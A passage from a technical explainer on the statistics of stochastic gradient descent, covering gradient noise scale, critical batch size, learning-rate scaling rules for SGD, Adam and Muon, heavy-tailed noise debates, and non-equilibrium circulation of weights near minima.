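K = K_min (1 + B_noise/B) and D = D_min (1 + B/B_noise)

At B = B_noise, a run needs twice the minimum of each. This is McCandlish and colleagues' critical batch size.

Comparing gradients at two batch sizes is enough to measure the simplified noise scale. The average squared length of a batch gradient is |∇L|² + (Tr C)/B. In the example, this is 101 for a batch of 10 and 11 for a batch of 100, which gives two equations for the two unknowns, |∇L|² and Tr C. When many processors share a batch, each computes a gradient on its own portion before they average the results, so training already produces the gradients needed for both measurements.

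The gradient noise scale also depends on η/B. In the quadratic model of Mandt and colleagues, the average of |∇L|² in the stationary state is (η/2B) Tr(HC), so the gradient noise scale settles at

Tr C / E|∇L|² = (2B/η) · Tr C/Tr(HC)

A higher η/B keeps the weights further up the sides of the bowl, where the gradient is larger, and so lowers the gradient noise scale. This holds whether or not a probability current circulates. Aach and colleagues found that in a GPT-style language model with a fixed batch size, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. An estimate of the critical batch size therefore depends partly on the settings of the run that produced it.

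### Holding η/B fixed

The linear scaling rule is to multiply the learning rate by κ when multiplying the batch size by κ. A run with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes one with a batch size of 1,024, a learning rate of 0.4 and a quarter as many steps. The rule might work because it keeps η/B fixed. A stretch of training that uses s examples contains s/B steps. If the stretch is short enough for ∇L and C to stay roughly constant, these steps together move the weights by −(η/B)s∇L on average and add noise with covariance (η/B)²sC. Both depend on η and B only through η/B. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, state the same result for the stochastic differential equation, which predicts the same distribution of weights after the same amount of data if η/B is fixed.

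The prediction covers the whole run, including the early part when the loss is still falling fast. It doesn't require a stationary state, let alone equilibrium, so the success of linear scaling is not evidence for either.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers found the linear rule by experiment before they had a good explanation for it. An early analysis suggested η ∝ √B, which keeps the noise in each step constant. But a larger batch also means fewer steps per pass through the data, so the total movement over a pass shrinks under this rule. In 2017, Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues derived the linear rule from the differential equation, and Priya Goyal and colleagues used the rule to train an image classifier on the large ImageNet dataset in one hour.

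Momentum changes the ratio to hold fixed. SGD with momentum keeps a running sum of gradients, v ← μv + g, and moves the weights by −ηv. Each gradient contributes to the current step with weight 1, to the next with weight μ, then μ², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − μ). If the loss changes little while a gradient still has a noticeable effect, the ratio becomes η/(B(1 − μ)), so momentum with μ = 0.9 has the same effect as a tenfold higher learning rate. A gradient's effect fades over a number of steps set by μ, so a larger batch spreads it over more examples. When the batch size grows by a factor of κ, replacing μ by μ^κ keeps that number of examples constant. For κ = 4, this changes μ from 0.95 to about 0.81.

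Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, requires a different rule. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. When noise dominates the gradient, this size is proportional to 1/√B, so a larger batch makes the steps longer. Malladi and colleagues show that when the batch size is multiplied by κ, the learning rate η therefore has to grow only as √κ, which keeps η/√B fixed. Their rule also multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ, where β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of Adam's two running averages, and divides the small constant ε by √κ. For a batch four times as large, η doubles, β₁ = 0.9 becomes 0.6, β₂ = 0.999 becomes 0.996 and ε halves.

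They tested the square-root rule by raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 for two image networks on CIFAR-10, and the performance gap was at most 3%. In larger tests on ImageNet and two language models, small-batch and large-batch runs differed by at most 1.5% in test accuracy or 0.5 in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token).

The derivation fails if the noise is much smaller than the gradient, because no differential equation of this kind then exists for Adam. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) also objects to the proof because the rule changes the equation's starting point, though not the equation itself. The starting point changes because the equation describes Adam's estimate of squared gradients relative to the noise variance, which depends on the batch size. This is a real gap if both runs start from the same raw estimate, but it probably matters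 only at the beginning of training, since the starting value's effect on a running average fades.

More recent tests give less support to a universal rule. Dang and colleagues studied Muon, an optimiser that balances the size of its updates to a weight matrix across directions. They tuned one configuration at a small batch size and then tried 216 scaling rules on language modelling and 648 on image classification. For Muon, matching the differential equation gives linear scaling, while minimising a bound on convergence gives square-root scaling. In language modelling, both did worse than leaving the settings unchanged at batch sizes of 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. The best rule there kept the learning rate fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. In image classification, the square-root rule did almost as well as full retuning.

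*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the best weight decay for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, grows in proportion to the batch size. A ratio that leaves out weight decay would not capture this effect.

Dang and colleagues trace the problem to differences between directions. In a quadratic model with a sign-based optimiser, they found that the best learning rate grows as √B in directions where curvature is low compared with the noise, and closer to linearly where it is high, so no single exponent suits both. They then tested this by increasing a language model's batch size 16-fold partway through training, with square-root scaling. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of the resulting loss gap over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap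 by at most 3%.

### When the differential equation is valid

Li, Tai and E's guarantee applies to sufficiently small learning rates, but they don't say how small. Simulating the differential equation directly would require computing the full gradient and noise covariance at many closely spaced times, which takes too much computation for a real network. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) introduced a test that needs less computation, stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*.

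SVAG divides the learning rate by a whole number l and replaces the batch gradient with a weighted combination of gradients g₁ and g₂ from two independent batches:

½(1 + √(2l − 1)) g₁ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) g₂

At l = 5 this is 2g₁ − g₂. The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, but their squares add up to 5, so the noise covariance is five times larger. Dividing the learning rate by five exactly offsets this increase, so the run has the same differential equation as before. At l = 1, SVAG is ordinary SGD. As l grows, its distribution approaches that of the differential equation, with an error proportional to 1/l. If the results barely change with l, the equation is a good model of the original run. SVAG takes l times as many steps as SGD.

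Li, Malladi and Arora found that the test accuracy of image networks in standard settings stayed the same as l increased. This supports the equation at practical learning rates, at least for the quantities they tracked. Malladi and colleagues got similar results with a version of the test for Adam.

Li, Malladi and Arora also derive a necessary condition for the differential equation to match SGD on scale-invariant networks, such as those with normalisation layers. In the long-run state, which they call equilibrium but which needs only to be stationary, the noise must outweigh the gradient. This follows from the balance of lengths behind the ideal gas law of the last section. Each SGD step adds η²(|∇L|² + Tr C/B) to the squared length of the weights, while the differential equation adds only the noise part, η² Tr C/B, over the same time. The two agree only if Tr C/B is much larger than |∇L|²,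 so B must be well below the gradient noise scale.

In the earlier example, with Tr C = 1000 and |∇L|² = 1, the growth under SGD is 1.1 times the growth under the equation at a batch size of 100, twice at 1,000, and eleven times at 10,000. The gradient noise scale therefore limits the range of batch sizes over which η/B is useful. Li, Malladi and Arora use a related condition to predict, from a single small-batch run, the largest batch size at which linear scaling works.

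The two-example toy case from the first section has no normalisation, but it breaks down in a similar way. With η/B fixed at 0.1, the differential equation gives the weight a variance of 0.05 at every batch size. The exact variance, η/(B(2 − η)), is close to that at B = 1 but rises to 0.1 at B = 10 and 1.0 at B = 19. At B = 20 the learning rate is 2, so each step overshoots the minimum by the weight's full distance from it, and the variance grows without limit.

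Linear scaling can also succeed when the differential equation fails. If each example's gradient is the same at all weights, one step with four times the batch size and learning rate moves the weights exactly as far as four ordinary steps on the same examples. This is true for any noise distribution, including ones that Brownian motion models badly. Linear scaling requires gradients to change little over the steps that the large batch replaces.

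### Critical batch size in language models

The critical batch size matters financially because larger batches let a developer spread training over more processors. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly on versions of OLMo, a family of open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. From a saved point in training, they started several branches with different batch sizes, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and trained each branch on 2 billion tokens. They took as the critical batch size the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller batches.

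In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The simplified gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower and, for the larger model, followed a different trend. Merrill and colleagues point out that the noise scale's derivation assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction, neither of which applies here.

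They then trained a 1-billion-weight model with a batch size that doubled twice during training. This run took 43% fewer steps than one with a small fixed batch and reached a slightly lower final loss, 2.543 against 2.549. A run with a large fixed batch took 75% fewer steps and reached 2.551. All three losses lie within the 0.01 tolerance used to define the critical batch size, so this comparison can't show exactly where the limit is. At the plateau, a branch of 2 billion tokens has only about 120 steps, which is little time to detect lasting damage.

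In November 2026, Aach and colleagues reported less negative results for the noise scale. Their study covers 433 AdamW runs on image classifiers, language models and image generators with up to 1 billion weights. As the loss fell, the noise scale generally rose with the critical batch size, and at a given loss it was roughly the same for small and large models. But it underestimated the critical batch size for language models and image generators, and overestimated it for classifiers.

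Part of the disagreement with Merrill and colleagues comes from definitions. Aach and colleagues count a batch as too large when it needs more than 20% extra data, while Merrill and colleagues' loss-recovery test is closer to finding the largest batch that still trains properly. The gap for classifiers largely closes under McCandlish and colleagues' more lenient definition, which allows efficiency to drop to 50%. Unequal curvature probably explains some of the rest. The noise scale is useful for judging whether a larger batch might help later in training, but its absolute value is not a reliable guide to batch size.

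Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. Merrill and colleagues also found that model size matters little. In their measurements, the critical batch size rises during training and then plateaus. The rise implies that longer runs can use larger batches on average, but Merrill and colleagues aren't sure that a curve with a plateau would produce a square-root law.

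Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, identifies a more basic problem with the formula D = D_min(1 + B/B_noise), which implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data. With AdamW, however, the best batch size is well above one and grows with the amount of data. Schaipp instead models the loss with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, and finds that the best batch size grows as D^0.566. For 100 billion tokens, his formula gives about 1.1 million tokens per batch, while DeepSeek's gives about 3.2 million.

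Developers still choose their batch-size schedules largely by hand, according to *LIBRA* (2026). Meta increased the batch size for Llama 3 from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million, and the batch size for MiniMax-01 rose from 16 million tokens to 128 million.

### A temperature or a similarity number?

In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) object to calling the learning rate η a temperature because it multiplies the drift as well as the noise. Heating the water around a bead makes the random kicks stronger but leaves the outside force on the bead unchanged. Raising η increases both the noise and SGD's response to the gradient.

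For isotropic noise and small steps, part of this objection can be answered with the Einstein relation, which gives temperature as the ratio of diffusion rate to mobility. If one SGD step counts as one unit of time, the mobility is η and the diffusion rate is η²c/(2B), so their ratio is ηc/(2B), the same temperature as before. The objection does show that η and B are not interchangeable. Halving the batch size doubles T without changing the mobility. Doubling the learning rate also doubles T, but it halves the number of steps the weights need to settle and brings them closer to instability.

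Ziyin and colleagues report that a higher learning rate can lower the fluctuations in a transformer, and this part of the objection is harder to answer. Under T = ηc/(2B), a higher learning rate can lower the fluctuations only if the weights move to a region where c is smaller. If c varies that much between regions, η/B alone can't determine the temperature.

Even so, η/B can predict which SGD runs will behave alike. Engineers similarly use the Reynolds number to match the flow around a scale model to the flow around a full-sized aircraft. This doesn't require the Reynolds number to be a temperature or the flow to be in equilibrium. The counterpart for Adam is η/√B, and Aach and colleagues found cases in which quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate gave nearly identical noise-scale curves. They call the gradient noise scale a "temperature of training" because well-tuned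 runs had nearly identical curves even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they picked the learning rate with the lowest final loss at each batch size, and runs with similar losses tend to have similar noise scales anyway. The tests by Malladi and colleagues are more convincing because the scaling rule fixed the large-batch settings in advance.

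## How does gradient noise differ from thermal noise?

Thermal noise on a bead in water comes from collisions with water molecules. It pushes the bead in every direction it can move, equally hard in each direction and at every position. The pushes add up to a Gaussian displacement and never stop. The usual derivation of the Gibbs distribution relies on all of these properties. Gradient noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual training examples, and it can lack every one of these properties.

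### Direction, rank and position

In the first section's bowl-shaped loss, the two weights had no common temperature because their noise was unequal. When noise and curvature don't line up, probability also circulates. In real networks, the noise is far stronger in some directions than in others. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) measured the eigenvalues of C, which are the noise variances along its principal directions. In LeNet, a small image network, the k-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as k^(−1.3), both before and after training. At that rate, the noise variance in the 1,000th direction is about 1/8,000 of that in the first.

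Gradient noise is absent in some directions. The matrix C combines the gradients of N examples after subtracting their mean, so its rank is at most N − 1. If a network has ten million weights and 50,000 training examples, at least 99.5% of the independent directions in weight space have no noise at any given moment. These directions change as the weights move, so SGD can still reach new regions, but it isn't guaranteed to visit each region as often as the Gibbs distribution requires.

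The strength of the noise also varies with the parameters θ, which alters the stationary distribution even if the noise is isotropic. In a region where the loss is constant and C = c(θ)I, the current is −(η/2B)∇(cp), which vanishes when p is proportional to 1/c. If the noise variance in one part of the region is a tenth of that in another, the density of runs is ten times higher in the part with less noise. The Gibbs distribution would give both parts the same density, because it depends only on the loss.

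### Why the noise follows the curvature

The noise covariance tends to resemble the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The reason is easiest to see for squared loss. Let f_i be the network's output on example i and e_i its error, so that ℓ_i = ½e_i² and the example's gradient is e_i∇f_i. At a minimum the full gradient is zero, and

C = (1/N) Σ_i e_i² ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ

H = (1/N) Σ_i ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ + (1/N) Σ_i e_i ∇²f_i

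The same products ∇f_i∇f_iᵀ appear in both the curvature and the noise covariance. If the output is sensitive to a weight, changing it raises the loss quickly, so the curvature is high. That sensitivity also turns each example's error into a large gradient, which makes the noise strong.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, make two approximations. They assume that the size of the error on an example is unrelated to ∇f_i, and they drop the second term of H, which contributes little in steep directions. The average of e_i² is 2L, so

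C ≈ 2L H

In the toy case with two examples, L = ½ and H = 1 at the minimum, which gives the correct value, C = 1.

For losses that are negative log-probabilities, a similar argument gives C ≈ H near a minimum. The argument requires the network's predicted probabilities to match the actual frequencies of the labels. Huang and Deng caution that the approximation can be poor in practice.

To test the first approximation, Mori and colleagues trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They compared the eigenvalues of the exact and approximate matrices at the start of training, after 50 passes through the data and after 500. The two sets agreed except for extremely small eigenvalues. This is good evidence about the sizes of the noise variances but not about their directions, since two matrices can have the same eigenvalues and different eigenvectors. In larger image networks,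 the total noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early in training, because ∇f_i was still changing.

The approximation ignores the full gradient, which is zero only at a minimum or a saddle. In the toy case, 2LH is 1 + θ², while the true C is 1 at every θ. The error is usually smaller in large networks, because the spread of the gradients is much larger than their mean.

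Errors can also differ systematically between inputs. Suppose half of the examples depend only on θ₁ and the other half depend only on θ₂, with equal sensitivity, but the errors are ten times larger in the first half. The curvatures are equal, but the noise variance is 100 times larger for θ₁. Xie and colleagues found that the top eigenvalues of C sometimes differed from those of H by more than a factor of ten, even near minima. At a saddle, C cannot match H, because H has negative eigenvalues and a covariance matrix cannot.

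### The spread of the weights in a valley

Alignment changes how far the weights move from the minimum. In a direction with curvature h and noise variance c, the weights settle at a variance of ηc/(2Bh). Thermal noise has the same c in every direction, so the variance is T/h. In a valley with curvature h = 1 across it and h = 0.01 along it, the temperature of 0.0016 from the first section gives a variance of 0.0016 across the valley and 0.16 along it. The typical distances from the minimum are 0.04 and 0.4, so the weights move ten times as far in the flat direction.

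If the noise is proportional to the curvature, c = ah for some constant a, then h cancels and the variance is

ηa/(2B)

in both directions. With a = 1 and the same η and B, it is 0.0016 across the valley and 0.0016 along it. In the flat direction the pull back to the minimum is 100 times weaker, but so is the noise variance.

The two kinds of noise also distribute the loss differently. In a thermal system, each direction of a bowl has the same average loss, T/2, which is 0.0008 here. Physicists call this equipartition. With aligned noise, the steep direction still has an average loss of 0.0008, but the flat one has only 0.000008.

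The aligned system is in equilibrium because it has no current, but its stationary distribution is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, whatever the valley's shape. Using SGD as a Bayesian sampler here would underestimate the uncertainty in the flat direction. Some measurements on trained networks even show more variance in steep directions than in flat ones.

### When the noise disappears

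The relation C ≈ 2LH also implies that the noise fades as the loss approaches zero, so the weights of a network large enough to fit every example can stop changing. Each set of weights with zero loss is a separate stationary state. The final weights therefore depend on the starting point and the path taken during training, whereas the Gibbs distribution that a system reaches at equilibrium depends on neither.

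Label noise restores gradient noise at zero loss. Label-noise SGD adds a fresh random perturbation to an example's label each time it uses the example. Labels that are wrong but fixed don't have this effect, because a large enough network can fit them. If the perturbations have variance s², then at zero loss C = (s²/N) Σ_i ∇f_i∇f_iᵀ. The errors are zero there, so H reduces to its first term, (1/N) Σ_i ∇f_i∇f_iᵀ, and C = s²H exactly.

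Huang and Deng describe the resulting motion as fast fluctuations around the set of zero-loss weights and a slow drift along it. The loss ½(uv − 1)² from the first section shows both. With the target 1 perturbed at random and r denoting the current error, one step changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. Multiplying out gives

u² − v² → (u² − v²)(1 − η²r²)

Every step with a non-zero error therefore brings u² and v² closer together. The curvature across the zero-loss curve is u² + v², which is 4.25 at u = 2, v = ½ and falls to its minimum of 2 at u = v = 1. With η = 0.01 and s = 1, the fluctuations across the curve settle within about 50 steps, while u² − v² takes about 7,000 steps to halve.

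In this example the drift leads to the flattest solution, but in some other models it favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. Huang and Deng stress that the outcome depends on the model and that the drift does not always lead to the flattest minimum.

### Escaping from a minimum

A loss surface can have many minima separated by barriers, and the noise determines how long the weights stay in each. For thermal noise, the rate of escape over a barrier of height ΔL follows the Arrhenius law:

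rate ∝ exp(−ΔL/T)

At T = 0.0016, the exponential factor is about 1/600 for a barrier of 0.01 and 1/360,000 for a barrier of 0.02.

Thermal noise also favours flat minima, but only because of their volume. The Gibbs probability of a basin is proportional to exp(−L*/T)/√(det H), where L* is the loss at its minimum and H is the Hessian there. If one minimum is 100 times flatter than another in a single direction and otherwise identical, it is ten times as probable. An extra loss of T ln 10, which is 0.0036 at T ≈ 0.00156, would cancel that advantage. In a large network, such factors multiply over many directions, so their product can be large.

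Alignment between the noise and the curvature makes the preference for flat minima much stronger. If the noise along the escape route is proportional to the curvature h there, so is the temperature in the exponent of the escape rate, and weights leave sharp minima far more easily than flat ones. Earlier theories of SGD already included this effect. Mori and colleagues added the dependence of the noise on the loss.

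Their derivation changes the clock. If the new time advances by L dt whenever ordinary time advances by dt, the noise has constant strength per unit of new time, and the force becomes −∇L/L, which equals −∇log L. The weights then move like a thermal particle on the landscape log L, with temperature ηh/B along the escape route. The barrier is log(L_s/L*), where L_s is the loss at the saddle, the lowest point on the ridge. Putting this into the Arrhenius law turns the exponential into a power. The full result is

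rate ∝ (L_s/L*)^(−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2))

where n is the number of directions with substantial curvature.

This law depends on the ratio of the two losses rather than their difference. With B = 1, η = 0.001, h = 100 and n = 2, the exponent is −10. Climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 then gives a factor of 2^(−10), or about 1/1,000. Climbing from 1 to 1.01 gives a factor of about 0.9, which hardly slows escape, although a thermal particle would face the same barrier in both cases. When L* = 0, there is no gradient noise and the escape rate is zero, whereas the Arrhenius law still predicts escape.

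Flatness now has a large effect. Halving h to 50 changes the exponent to −20, which reduces the factor for a doubling of the loss to about one in a million. The formula also favours minima with few steep directions, because noise in more directions makes the weights more likely to be far from the minimum, where the noise is stronger. Above n = 2(B/(ηh) + 1), which is 22 for h = 100, the weights cannot stay near the minimum.

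The evidence for the power law is indirect. Because barrier crossings are hard to identify in a real network, Mori and colleagues measured how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold. In linear regression, where the loss has a single minimum and no barriers, the times matched the formula. In a network with ten hidden units, the times grew as a power of the threshold, but the exponent matched only after they set n to 9, having estimated it at about 10. These tests support the predicted fluctuations of the loss around a minimum, but they don't show that the weights cross real barriers at the predicted rate. The theory also assumes that C ≈ 2LH holds throughout the basin, although the derivation of this approximation applies near the minimum.

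A preference for flat minima does not by itself explain good performance on new data. In the uv example, the points (1, 1) and (2, ½) have different curvatures but give the same output.

### The dispute over heavy tails

The discussion so far has assumed that gradient noise has finite variance. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* that this assumption fails in deep learning. They proposed that each component of the noise follows an α-stable distribution. This distribution is Gaussian at α = 2, but for smaller α its tails fall off as 1/|x|^(1+α) and its variance is infinite. The covariance matrix C would then not exist, and neither would any temperature based on it.

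Under heavy-tailed noise, the weights make sudden jumps, known as Lévy flights. They can leave a basin in a single jump longer than the distance to its edge, without climbing the barrier. The escape time therefore depends on the basin's width and barely on its depth. With α = 1.5, doubling the width makes escape take 2.8 times as long. This would explain a preference for wide minima without alignment. Şimşekli and colleagues estimated α for fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets and found strongly non-Gaussian noise in every case. Larger batches barely changed the estimate. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also reports this result.

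Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, questioned these estimates because the estimator works only if the noise is α-stable with independent, identically distributed components. They drew 1,000 batches at fixed weights, projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions and applied standard tests for Gaussian data. In ResNet-18, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training at a batch size of 4,096, only early in training at 256, and never at 32. Averages of α-stable variables keep the same α, so α-stable noise that was non-Gaussian at a batch size of 32 would have stayed non-Gaussian at 4,096. However, each random direction mixes many weights, so the tests can miss heavy tails in a few of them.

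Xie and colleagues traced the disagreement to the difference between the distribution of all the weights' gradients at a single step and the distribution of one weight's gradient over many batches. In an untrained LeNet on CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 100, the gradients across all 62,006 weights fitted a power law at 81.8% of steps. When single weights were followed over batches, 66.8% of them passed the test for a Gaussian and none passed the test for a power law. Only the variation over batches is gradient noise. Pooling weights whose noise is Gaussian but varies widely in strength produces heavy tails by itself. This pooling would also explain why the batch size seemed not to matter, since a larger batch shrinks every variance by the same factor and leaves the shape of the mixture unchanged.

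A Gaussian doesn't describe the noise in the remaining third of the weights. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concludes that the noise belongs to neither class. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, explain that many batches are too small for the central limit theorem to make the noise close to Gaussian. They prove that the variance is finite if the data have finite fourth moments and the network uses common activation functions. If one example in 1,000 has a very large gradient, only about 3% of batches of 32 contain such an example, so the noise is usually small, with occasional spikes. A batch of 4,096 contains about four such examples on average, which makes the distribution much smoother.

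### Heavy-tailed weights from light-tailed noise

The weights can have heavy tails even if the data do not. In linear regression with one weight, the SGD step is

θ → (1 − ηx²)θ + ηxy

where x is the input and y the label. The random factor in front of θ is multiplicative noise. Suppose, as a simplified version, that a step doubles the weight with probability 0.1, halves it otherwise, and then adds a small bounded random number. The weight usually shrinks, but a run of doublings makes it grow exponentially, and the probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length. Together these give a power law: the chance that |θ| exceeds t falls roughly as t^(−3.2). If doublings have probability 0.25, the power is −1.6 and the variance of the weight is infinite, although every single kick is bounded.

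Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, prove that this mechanism operates in a broad class of models and optimisers, including some with non-convex losses. The result of Mori and colleagues is similar but in continuous time. In one dimension, Gaussian noise proportional to the loss gives a stationary density proportional to L^(−(1 + B/(ηh))), whereas the Gibbs distribution is exponential in L. Heavy-tailed weights are therefore not evidence of heavy-tailed gradient noise. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) makes the same distinction and reports light-tailed gradient noise in all its experiments.

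### Word frequencies and language models

Uneven word frequencies are a more obvious source of extreme gradients in language models. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In the web text used for *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026), the 30 most common kinds of token make up about a third of the text, while the rarest third is spread over 49,059 kinds. A token that occurs once per million is absent from about three-quarters of batches of 262,000 tokens, so the gradient for the weights that encode it as an input is usually zero, with an occasional spike. Huang and Deng report the view that such word frequencies, and not SGD itself, cause the heavy-tailed gradients in language models.

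Rare words slow training even without gradient noise. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simple dataset, that full gradient descent learns rare classes slowly, while a method that uses only the gradient's sign is unaffected by class frequency. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, found that when word frequencies follow a power law with the exponent seen in natural text, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem. Adam's advantage on text is therefore not good evidence for heavy-tailed noise.

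Research on language-model optimisers nonetheless often starts from that assumption. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained nanoGPT, a small language model, and found that the gradient noise had heavier tails than a Gaussian at the weights they sampled. The size of the noise also grew roughly in proportion to the gradient. They estimated the tail index with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues, so the same objections apply to their estimate. Their histograms are better evidence that the noise is non-Gaussian, but no finite sample can establish that a variance is infinite.

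*On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (Oowada and Iiduka, November 2026) separated two questions that were often conflated in the dispute. Drawing batches from a fixed, finite dataset cannot produce infinite variance, because only finitely many gradients are possible at any given weights. If the data come from a heavy-tailed population, however, the variance can keep growing as the dataset grows. Infinite variance is possible when training on an endless stream of fresh examples, but the evidence for it in real networks is weak. Non-Gaussian noise at practical batch sizes is well supported, especially for language models.

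Non-Gaussian noise matters least among the departures from a heat bath for the spread of the weights in a bowl-shaped valley. If the noise covariance C is finite and constant, it determines the variance of the weights regardless of the shape of the noise's tails. The weights also average the noise over roughly 1/(ηh) steps. At η = 0.1, this is 1,000 steps in a direction with h = 0.01, enough to smooth out many spikes, but only ten steps where h = 1. A Gaussian model of the weights is therefore most likely to fail in the steepest directions.

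## Why do the weights keep circulating after the loss levels off?

SGD's weights keep moving at the bottom of a valley, and they can circulate, going one way round more often than the other. A bead in a heat bath also keeps moving after its average energy has levelled off, but a film of its motion looks the same played forward or backward. Whether the weights circulate depends on how the directions of the noise compare with those of the curvature.

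### The condition for equilibrium

Near a minimum, the loss is roughly ½θᵀHθ and the noise is roughly constant. With D = (η/2B)C, the SGD equation becomes

dθ = −Hθ dt + √(2D) dW

This is the quadratic model of Mandt and colleagues. Godrèche and Luck (2018), in *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, analyse the general class of linear equations to which it belongs. The covariance matrix of the stationary Gaussian, now written S, satisfies

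HS + SH = 2D

The pull towards the minimum narrows the distribution at the rate on the left, and the noise widens it at the rate on the right.

The gradient of a Gaussian density p is −S⁻¹θ p. Substituting this into the current J = −Hθ p − D∇p gives

J = (DS⁻¹ − H) θ p

The current vanishes everywhere only if HS = D. Because D is symmetric, HS then equals its transpose SH, so H commutes with S and therefore also with D. Conversely, if HD = DH, then S = H⁻¹D solves the covariance equation and makes the current zero. The weights therefore settle into equilibrium if and only if

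HD = DH

Two symmetric matrices commute when they share a set of perpendicular axes. In the valley, this requires the noise along one axis of curvature to be uncorrelated with the noise along any axis of different curvature. Isotropic noise meets this condition, and so does noise that acts independently along each axis, even if it is much stronger along some axes than others. In *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, Itin (2026) proves that the same condition applies to SGD's discrete steps if the noise is Gaussian.

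Noise proportional to H also meets the condition. If the approximation C ≈ 2LH were exact, there would be no current near a minimum, so any circulation there comes from the part of the noise that the approximation leaves out.

Such noise can arise in a small regression problem. Suppose the two inputs are x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = ±√3, in all four combinations equally often, and each label is too high or too low with equal probability. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvatures are 1 and 3. When the label errors are the same size in every combination, the noise in the two weights is uncorrelated and the process reaches equilibrium. When the squared label error is three times as large for inputs with the same sign as for inputs with opposite signs, the noise correlation is 0.5 and the weights circulate.

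### A worked example

The following is a calculation, not a measurement. Take curvatures h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, and let D have 1 in both diagonal entries and the correlation ρ = 0.5 in both off-diagonal entries. Each entry of S is 2D_ij/(h_i + h_j), so the variances of the weights are 1 and 1/3 and their covariance is 0.25. The off-diagonal entries of HS are 0.25 and 0.75, while those of D are both 0.5, so HS ≠ D and there is a current. Dividing J by p gives the average velocity of the runs at each point:

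v = (−3θ₁ + 12θ₂, −4θ₁ + 3θ₂)/13

This flow carries probability clockwise around tilted ellipses.

The loops arise because the two weights return to the minimum at different speeds. The correlation makes kicks that push both weights up or both down stronger than kicks that push them in opposite directions. After a kick from the minimum to (1, 1), θ₂ falls back three times as fast as θ₁, so the return path runs below the diagonal and completes a clockwise loop. A kick to (−1, −1) also gives a clockwise loop. Kicks toward (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give anticlockwise loops, but these kicks are weaker, so their loops only partly cancel the clockwise ones.

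The entropy production rate in this example is

ρ²/(1 − ρ²) · (h₁ − h₂)²/(h₁ + h₂) = 1/3

per unit of time. It is zero if the noise is uncorrelated or the curvatures are equal. At η = 0.01, 1,000 steps last ten units of time, so a film of them gives average log-odds of 3.3 in favour of the correct direction, or about 28 to 1. The regression problem above has the same rate even though its two noise variances are unequal, because Godrèche and Luck show that a linear change of coordinates, such as rescaling a weight, leaves entropy production unchanged.

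Multiplying D by a constant multiplies S by the same constant but doesn't change v or the entropy production rate. Halving the learning rate halves D, so the loops shrink by a factor of √2 and the weights need twice as many steps to go round. Over the same length of time t = kη, it is just as easy to tell whether a film of the weights is running forward or backward. Lowering the learning rate therefore never makes the process reversible in this continuous model.

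The circulation would be hard to see in a plot of the path, which would look like a scribble with a slight clockwise bias. The average flow takes about 13 units of time to complete one turn, while even the slower weight's position loses most of its correlation with an earlier position within one or two units.

### A potential that differs from the loss

Chaudhari and Soatto define a potential Φ as −(η/2B) times the logarithm of SGD's stationary density. They prove that the distribution of the weights moves steadily towards the minimum of a free energy, which is the average of Φ minus η/2B times the entropy. Every stationary distribution minimises a free energy built from its own logarithm, so their more important finding is that Φ generally differs from the loss L. The most probable weights therefore need not be at a minimum of L.

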